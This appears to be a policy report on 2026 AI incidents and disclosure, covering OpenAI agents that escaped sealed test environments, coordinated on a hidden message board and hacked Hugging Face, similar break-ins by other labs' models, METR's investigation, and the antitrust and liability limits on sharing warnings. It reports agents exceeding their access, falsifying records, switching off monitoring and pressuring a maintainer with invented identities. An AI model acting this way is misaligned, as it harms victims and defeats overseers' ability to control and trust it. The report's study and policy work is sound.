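Hugging Face detected the intruders with an AI system that sorts through its security alerts. Within days, the company disclosed in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack and that it didn't know which model the agent used. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data, neither company knew yet that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's own agents. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its research systems on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled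 two of them because the intruder had used them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

The parties now disagree about who discovered what. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Both accounts are incomplete, because OpenAI detected the intrusion into its own systems but connected it with the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face replied. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the same order of events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

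OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face about the stolen passwords even if Hugging Face had kept the attack secret. It's less clear that OpenAI would have told the public. By 20 July, Hugging Face had published its account, the police were involved and the investigators had the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping its part secret.

### The warnings before the attack

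OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- **26 May.** Agents in training got onto the internet through a flaw in the software that supplies them with program packages. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
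- **27 June.** A monitoring tool noticed agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- **5 July.** After the package software crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control over it. They took it offline and tightened the rules for using it.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed the hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

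Until the attack, these incidents were all near misses or close to it. They resemble the earlier example of an agent trying passwords on a forgotten proxy server, except that OpenAI's agents succeeded.

On 6 July, a day after staff found the damage, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the package software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Reporting a flaw to a software maker is routine and involves admitting very little. But OpenAI's account of those weeks mentions no warning to other developers that agents were working together to get around their controls. According to the report, even the OpenAI leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realise at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered.

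So the flaw reached the right people within a day, while news of the agents' behaviour did not even reach the company's leadership. This is roughly what one would expect from the incentives and from the FMF's categories, which clearly cover vulnerabilities but not failures of control.

On 26 May, 46 days before the attack, agents used exposed Hugging Face keys to set up a small relay program on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the attack, and it may not have known about the relay in May. If it had known and told Hugging Face, the platform could have started looking for this kind of misuse weeks earlier. With an early warning, other developers could also have checked whether their own test environments were really sealed. Such checks can be quick, as Anthropic found its three break-ins one day after it started looking.

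### One admission leads to another

Anthropic began its search on 23 July because of an announcement OpenAI had made two days earlier, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same company, and Claude gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a malicious program that ran on 15 real computers.

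Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face, which used its own AI systems to monitor for intruders, seems to have been more alert than most victims.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the break-ins too. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had only about a 4% chance of finding one. Anthropic had to search all the runs, and it had no obvious reason to do so until a competitor admitted to a similar problem.

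Anthropic urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. It also listed differences between its own incidents and OpenAI's. Claude had used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic considered its case closer to an operational failure than a failure to train the model properly. Disclosure is more attractive to the second company than to the first, because the second can compare itself favourably with the first.

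On 5 August, six days after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta disclosed that one of its models had got onto the internet during a test and hacked another company. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Matias and Zhang write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that after OpenAI's incident, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

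That is true of Anthropic, which says so itself. The timing suggests it is also true of Meta, though Meta may have heard from its contractor instead. It fits Google least well, because seven weeks passed between Anthropic's post and Google's confirmation, which came only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google may have searched its records in August and decided not to publish, or it may have known since May.

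### The contractor they shared

Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same contractor, the security company Irregular, for these tests. According to the Associated Press, an Irregular spokesperson said Meta's case involved the problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. The reports on Google don't establish whether its case involved the same problem.

There is no public evidence that the three developers warned each other directly. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, three days before it told the public. Irregular then had good reason to check every client's tests, and Meta's disclosure nine days later is consistent with such a check. Google's confirmation came 53 days after Anthropic's call. Anthropic could also have sent a confidential warning through the FMF that outsiders would not have seen.

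A shared contractor may be able to spread this kind of warning fastest, because it knows which clients used the faulty environment. But it may have promised each client confidentiality, and it would rather not publicize its own mistake. Developers could address both problems in their contracts. A contractor that found a test environment had been open to the internet would have one day to tell every client that had used it, without naming the client whose agent gained access. Developers would then know which of their records to search.

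### What outsiders found

Australians learned of the Medicare break-in from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who announced it after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend". The government had itself known for two weeks before the announcement, though it may have spent that time checking what the agent had done.

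The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised anything. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Three days later, Transluce reported the failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada. It said it couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI, although they resembled other activity it had attributed to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and was in contact with Canadian officials.

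Government testers were another source. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported on 5 August that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions in security tests. On 23 October, Anthropic published a review of what seems to be one of the same incidents. While the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5, the model had invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic said it was "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack once it had started. If both accounts concern the same tests, Anthropic's explanation came 79 days after the press report.

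The incident Anthropic disclosed on 9 October was much less serious. While practising tasks on random web pages, a small Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a message saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the message as spam. Almost nobody would have noticed if Anthropic had not reported the incident. Aviation reporting systems collect large numbers of similarly minor failures, and Anthropic may have found this one easier to admit once its serious cases were public.

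The latest case in the table arose in a test by Trajectory Labs, a research company, rather than by a developer. Trajectory Labs was studying how agents react to an impossible task when some of them began probing Epoch AI's website on 20 October. Epoch AI noticed the activity itself. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of both organisations' published accounts, Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. Developers can't find incidents caused by customers by searching their own test records, so their disclosures will miss many cases like this one unless customers report them.

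### How many cases are still private

The public may know about only a small part of the cases. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If those figures are right, OpenAI had published at most about a third. It may not have disclosed the larger number voluntarily, since the attorney general had served it with a subpoena in October. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are incidents OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has tested the allegations.

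OpenAI has told some of those affected privately. In its updates to the July statement, it said that agents had used exposed passwords or keys for four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and for a few more in other tests. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly. A private notice lets the owner change the passwords, which is most urgent, but it doesn't inform other developers.

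Other counts are even harder to compare. The safety organisation METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These numbers can all be correct, because one attack by 700 agents could count as one incident, as 700, or as many thousands of suspicious actions. Until developers agree on what to count, a company's published total will depend as much on how it defines an incident as on how safe its agents are.

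### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate how its agents had behaved, separately from the outside review of its monitoring system. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

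They answered seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or concealed what they were doing. About 1,200 agents had used a secret message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The investigators also found a different motive from the one OpenAI first gave. In July, OpenAI had said that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers within hours. They mainly wanted to understand the program that scored the test, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Another developer that read only the July statement might have concluded that it just had to hide its answer keys better.

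OpenAI set the period for the investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports the narrower range of 7 to 13 July, which is where almost all of the records that the investigators read came from. The agreement left out many of the questions that matter most for preventing another attack:

- the earlier incidents in training, and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
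- how far the security compromise extended
- how OpenAI had investigated and what it planned to change
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour

No one outside OpenAI examined why the warnings of May and June did not lead the company to stop. The public has only OpenAI's account, and METR did not see it before publication or check its claims.

The investigators had good access in some ways. They read the agents' unedited reasoning in about 1,300 records, talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, and could ask for more data. On their first two visits they had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, which the investigators estimate covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

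But the three investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, or search OpenAI's systems directly. The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records. There was far too much text for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them.

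OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some background on the main model's training. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the removals it marks.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing. It says its staff knew while drafting the report that a harsh one might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Any investigation that depends on an invitation has this weakness, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it. Shortly before agreeing to these terms, METR had called for investigators to have much broader access,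 including to the models involved and their training data.

### GovAI's criticism and the developers' replies

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, argues that the public learned of these incidents despite the reporting laws. It notes that they became known only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers.

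The Hugging Face case is Kara's main example. Californian officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, even though hundreds of agents had broken into another company. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

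- include near misses in compulsory reporting
- include incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- make it easier to tell whose agent did something
- specify which records developers must keep
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- make developers plan and carry out repairs, and share the lessons across the industry

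The year's events support the proposals on identifying agents and keeping records particularly well. Hugging Face couldn't tell which model had attacked it, Transluce couldn't be sure who had sent the agents to the Canadian site, and Epoch AI had to rely on a research company to identify the model. METR's investigators had to work with records that were partly missing or false.

The FMF would leave most reports of near misses to voluntary channels. OpenAI's conduct between May and July counts against that position, since the only outside warning in its account of those weeks went to JFrog. But a law requiring reports might not have produced one either. In June, the staff on duty looked into the agents' activity and decided that the test could continue. People who don't think an event is serious enough to stop a test are unlikely to think it serious enough to report to the government. A rule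 would work better if it named specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment, so that nobody had to judge how serious they were.

Matias and Zhang add that New York's new law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and agreeing on standards for them. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this.

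OpenAI has responded to its critics by saying that it has been unusually open. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that California's lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He points to the technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that disobey instructions.

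OpenAI published more about its failure than any other developer in the table, and some of the attorney general's evidence against the company comes from its own disclosures. In October, for example, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and the complaint now cites this. Google, which confirmed its three break-ins only when a newspaper asked, is not a defendant in the case.

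OpenAI's monitoring also seems to have improved, though its response still needed to. According to California's complaint, OpenAI took minutes to detect the agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, compared with eight days in July. The training run continued for another two hours before a person stopped it.

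## Competition law, liability and secrecy

If an AI agent escapes from a developer's test network, an engineer there could warn rival companies in one email, but the developer's lawyers will probably want to read it first. Their main concern is competition law, which makes some exchanges of information between rivals illegal. They will also consider lawsuits, investors, trade secrets, users' privacy and the risk that readers will misuse the details.

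### Why rivals can't discuss everything

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, protects customers from companies that agree to stop competing. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing and a few other kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, so a good purpose is no defense. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

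Companies can break competition law by exchanging information even if they don't agree on what to charge. In 1969, the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of cardboard-box makers that told each other, on request, the latest price each had charged a particular customer. Each company was still free to set its own prices, but a few sellers dominated the market and the exchange weakened price competition.

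Courts look mainly at how concentrated the market is and what kind of information the companies exchange. Frontier AI has only a few developers, which counts against them. The information itself raises more suspicion if it:

- concerns prices, costs, output or customers
- describes future plans, such as release dates, instead of past events
- identifies a particular company instead of giving an average
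- stays hidden from customers

Customers can sue for three times what they lost. Suppose two developers agree to postpone their new models for three months. A hospital that pays $50,000 a month for an old model, and would have paid $30,000 for a new one, loses $60,000 and could claim $180,000. Thousands of other customers could do the same.

The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bans agreements and looser coordination that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It applies to American companies when their conduct affects the European market. A single meeting can be enough to break the rule. EU courts presume that a company receiving a rival's plans will use them, so a developer that gets an unwanted email about a competitor's release date should object clearly or report it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

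Companies are exempt from the ban if they prove that their cooperation brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. They have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, since the European Commission no longer approves agreements in advance.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had not fixed prices. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. A common form for reporting jailbreaks would be similar to the standard filler neck, while an agreement that nobody needs to test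 a model for more than six weeks would be much closer to the cartel. Competition law can protect safety by stopping rivals from agreeing to do less safety work.

### The precedent from cybersecurity

US companies had similar fears about warning each other of hackers. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement to reassure them. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, but not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

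The statement described only how the two agencies would act, so customers and state governments could still sue. Congress gave stronger protection in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange certain information about cyber threats or help each other.

This protection fits some AI warnings much better than others. If hackers try to steal a model's weights, the developer can share the technical traces under the 2015 act. Jailbreaks fit less clearly, because a user who tricks a model into answering a forbidden question hasn't necessarily attacked a computer system. Distillation fits worse, because the act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. A developer could use the act to report the internet address from which an escaped agent attacked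 a server, but probably not to explain how training had encouraged the attack.

The act also states that it does not permit rivals to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or information about future competitive planning, so it does not protect an agreement to delay a release. The protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then renewed it only temporarily.

### Six messages between developers

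The table shows how a cautious lawyer might rate six private messages from company A to company B. A court would also consider the rest of the companies' relationship.

| Message | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This spreadsheet prompt defeats our safeguards on biology. Here is the fix." | Very low | It is technical, concerns an existing product and reveals no plans |
| "Our agent left a sealed test network through a forgotten proxy server." | Low | It describes a past event, and A can leave out what the model is for |
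| "These 40 accounts are distilling our model." | Low to moderate | It may identify customers, and a joint decision to refuse them could look like a boycott |
| "Our unreleased model can find flaws in power-grid software." | Moderate | The warning is useful, but it also shows B how advanced A's next product is |
| "We will test our next model for ten weeks and release it in July." | High | B learns A's release date and can adjust its own plans |
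| "We will wait until October if you do." | Very high | It proposes an agreement to withhold products, which a court might treat as illegal *per se* |

A could make the fifth message much safer by removing the date and publishing the promise of ten weeks' testing, so that customers see it too. But publishing a statement doesn't always make it safe. In 2006, the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a public call with investors to signal how the company and its only rival could end a price war. A developer that publicly offers to delay a model if its competitors do the same could face a similar accusation.

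A trusted third party can reduce the risk, but companies can't make an illegal agreement legal by sending their messages through somebody else.

Safety information can also reveal costs. If two developers privately compared how much computing power their monitoring uses and discussed what to charge customers for it, they would be close to fixing prices.

Competition law therefore restricts disclosure meant to reassure rivals much more than disclosure meant to help them learn. Developers can learn from a rival's past failures without knowing its plans. In the assurance game described earlier, however, a developer chooses caution only if it expects its rival to be cautious too, so it needs information about the rival's plans, which is the kind courts view with the most suspicion.

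### The dispute over a waiver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a narrow antitrust waiver so competing developers can coordinate on safety without risking accusations of collusion, according to PYMNTS. He published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging developers to restrain work on the most advanced systems.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed about the law, saying on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver to work together on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited airlines as a precedent.

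FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He compared them to "moat digging" by AI companies that wanted barriers to keep out challengers, according to NDTV Profit. Some smaller technology companies also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones. Suppose the leading developers agree that every new model needs $50 million of testing. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue, but a start-up might have to spend everything it had raised.

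Other current and former officials saw no need for a waiver either. Mondaq quotes three of them:

- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing law can accommodate coordination on safety, and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, who held that post earlier, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.
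- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products, and that AI has no exemption from them.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

The case for new legislation rests on what companies' lawyers fear as well as what the law prohibits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that in-house lawyers can't simply let researchers contact a rival, because whether the contact is legal depends on the facts of each case. The Justice Department and the FTC made this harder in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion, but the answer often takes months. The article was written by people who helped develop a proposal like the one now before Congress,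 so it is not a neutral source.

The best evidence from proponents of an antitrust exemption is testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). He told Congress that the FMF's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Distillation costs these companies money and they want to stop it, so lack of interest can't explain their caution. However, the FMF's members would also benefit from an exemption.

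The sceptics also have good evidence, since FMF members have exchanged jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities since March 2025 without an exemption. The agencies can also work faster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to respond within seven days to questions about joint efforts to fight it. A similar promise for AI safety would remove much of the delay, though it wouldn't prevent lawsuits by customers.

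Amodei and Lehane may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Developers probably don't need an exemption to share warnings or work on test methods, but they may need one to agree to slow down. Just Security notes that courts have not been receptive to public safety as a justification for restricting competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. A developer that defended a joint pause because racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

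Even sharing access with the government could raise competition-law problems. A recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release new frontier models. If three developers wanted to offer 90 days, each might fear losing customers by doing it alone. An agreement to do it together would solve that problem but would also delay three competing products by two months.

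### The Banks-Schiff bill

U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks, or that agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

The bill covers the potential for AI to do any of six things:

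- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including through theft or distillation, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
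- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those four countries

The bill could cover many near misses because it refers to potential harm and includes training and testing. For example, the incident involving the agent on the forgotten proxy server could fit the fourth category.

Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve other purposes. This may be hard to prove even for efforts to block distillation, because they protect revenue as well as national security. A joint delay is even harder to defend if one of the companies is behind its competitors and gains time to catch up.

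Recipients could use the information only for security purposes and would need internal controls to keep it away from other work. The bill's protection for information sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of prices or costs. Unlike the 2015 act, the bill does not also exclude exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. These omissions make the bill more useful, because developers need to discuss suspicious customers to stop distillation and need to discuss their plans to coordinate a delay, but they also make it easier to abuse.

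*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google among the bill's supporters and says that price-fixing and similar conduct would stay illegal. However, the bill's list of prohibited conduct applies only to information sharing. The main protection against abuse of agreed delays is the exclusive-purpose test.

Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before beginning an agreed delay, but would not need its approval. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall. The public could not obtain the notice through a records request, so customers and smaller rivals might not know that an agreement existed, which would make it hard for them to challenge.

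The senators first tried to add the measure to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July prints an earlier version, which protected exchanges of information about a coordinated delay but did not explicitly protect an agreement to carry it out. That version also gave the Attorney General more power to decide that companies had acted in bad faith. The Senate did not vote on the amendment that day. The next day, Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's website (2026). The sponsors introduced the measure as a separate bill on 23 July, with companion sponsors from both parties in the House.

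Reports in September differed on how far the measure had got. Claims Journal cited an unnamed source who said it was now part of the defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to add it. At the end of November, lawmakers were still arguing over what the bill should contain, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the final text leaves the measure out and Congress doesn't pass it separately, it will expire in early January, when the new Congress begins.

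New guidance from the agencies would be quicker. In September, Woodward referred to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and the Justice Department was reportedly considering something similar for AI. But on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether existing law was enough or companies needed clearer guidance. Neither guidance nor a new US law would protect developers from the European Commission, which could still fine them for a joint delay that was legal in the United States.

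### When a warning becomes evidence

Companies also worry that reporting a failure will help someone sue them. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, and a company's admissions are usually good evidence against it, as in California's case against OpenAI.

Receiving a warning carries legal risk too. If B ignores A's message about proxy servers and B's own agent later escapes through one, the message is evidence that B knew of the danger, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that B never receive it.

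Companies usually protect sensitive findings through legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a client and its lawyers out of court. A company can ask its lawyers to direct an investigation and keep the findings within a small group. But privilege does not cover the facts in those communications, and sharing a privileged report with a competitor normally ends the protection.

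The American bank Capital One lost a dispute over legal privilege after hackers stole data on about 100 million people in 2019. Its lawyers had hired a security company to investigate, but a judge ordered the bank to give the company's report to the people suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also sent copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A developer that wants a report to stay privileged therefore has to withhold it from many of the engineers who could learn from it.

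Legislators can reduce the legal risk of disclosure by limiting the use of shared safety analyses in lawsuits. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to specialised safety organisations. Patients who sue generally can't obtain these analyses, but they can still use the original medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of an incident but not the AI agent's logs. Victims would then have to pay experts to repeat the developer's analysis using the logs.

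### What investors have to know

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, so they must follow US rules on informing investors. A listed company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule mainly concerns attacks on the company's own systems, and it is less clear how it applies when a company's AI agent attacks somebody else.

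A private warning between developers can create legal risk. If engineers at five competitors learn that a listed company's model has hacked three businesses, they have information that could move the company's share price, and anyone who trades on it may be committing a crime. If the warning describes a serious loss of control while the company is telling investors that its systems are safe, shareholders may later use the warning to argue that the company misled them.

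A company can require recipients of a warning to sign confidentiality agreements and ban them from trading, but this discourages the company from sending the warning to everyone who could use it. It can also tell the public at the same time, which treats investors equally but may alert attackers before other developers have fixed the problem.

### Protecting trade secrets

US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that publishes the reward it used in reinforcement learning loses that protection for good. If it shares the reward under a confidentiality agreement, it keeps its legal rights, but it may struggle to prove that a competitor's next model benefited from the disclosure.

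Compulsory disclosure raises similar concerns. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* includes the objection that outside audits and data-sharing requirements could expose companies' trade secrets and private records.

The standard remedy is to limit how recipients may use the information, as the FMF does with its list of permitted purposes. Companies can also set up a "clean team", whose members read the confidential information but do no related product work for a time. This protects the sender, and it helps the recipient if the sender later accuses it of copying. But if five engineers each cost $1 million a year, a six-month ban would cost $2.5 million. A large developer can afford that more easily than a start-up, so strict limits may leave the smallest companies without warnings.

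### Users' words in incident reports

Reports of misuse may contain users' conversations, which can include medical details, company secrets or the names of people who never used the model. European data protection law restricts how companies share personal data, even after they replace a name with a code. Developers therefore try to anonymise their reports, but text is difficult to anonymise.

Sharing a conversation in which a user attacked an AI model can expose the user's identity, even with the name removed. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches about her town and people with her surname. An AI conversation can reveal much more than a list of searches. A developer can share a summary instead, but other developers may then be unable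 to reproduce the attack.

According to Senator Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary customers. Developers could find such campaigns more easily by comparing records. Just Security cites a proposal to share signs such as network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts.

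Two companies could compare hashes to learn whether they had received the same prompt without revealing its text, but an attacker could avoid a match by adding a space. Patterns of behaviour are harder to disguise, but relying on them can flag innocent users. A researcher wrongly included on a shared list of suspicious accounts could lose access to every leading model at once. The companies would need an appeals process, which takes staff and time.

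### Details that would help attackers

Some safety disclosures are dangerous because accurate details can help an attacker. For example, a developer that reports exactly which questions a model answered about making a virus may show an attacker what to ask. The usual remedies are to share fewer details, limit the recipients or wait until other developers have fixed the weakness.

Developers can sometimes share a defence instead of the dangerous information. In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced a filter that distinguishes worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. Another developer could use such a filter without learning the secrets behind it. However, that developer would have difficulty checking what the filter misses, because the people who know may not be allowed to disclose it.

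Limiting who receives sensitive information works only if the sender already has a list of people it trusts. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two scientific journals to omit details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials wanted scientists who needed the details to receive them privately, but they had no practical system for deciding who qualified. The board changed its advice the following March, and the journals published the papers. AI developers should agree on recipients before they have an urgent warning to send.

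Waiting to disclose also becomes riskier as competitors catch up. Meserole told Congress that foreign developers now match new American capabilities in about four to six months, compared with 12 to 18 months before. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous ability in its model and waits 90 days before telling the people who could defend against it. By his figures, that delay would once have used up a sixth to a quarter of the time before a foreign model could do the same, and would now use up half to three-quarters.

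## Checking what developers disclose and whether they keep their promises

Careless developers have as much reason as careful ones to claim that they are careful, so a disclosure's value depends on how likely a false one is to be caught.

### What an unchecked statement is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival is cautious, and the rival then declares that it will finish all its safety tests before release. Perhaps 95% of cautious developers would say this, but so would 80% of careless ones, because saying it costs nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is cautious is now

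(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80) = 0.57 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 64%.

That is just short of the two-thirds at which caution starts to pay in the assurance game described earlier, so the company still races. Now add a check that exposes 70% of false declarations. If the check finds nothing wrong, the estimate becomes

0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.4 × 0.80 × 0.3) = 0.57 ÷ 0.666 ≈ 86%.

Being able to check a rival's statement can make it safe for a company to be cautious, even if the rival says exactly what it would have said without the check. How good the check has to be depends on how much the company already trusted the rival.

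| Belief before the declaration | After an unchecked declaration | After one that survives the 70% check | Share of false declarations a check must expose to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 63% | 75% |
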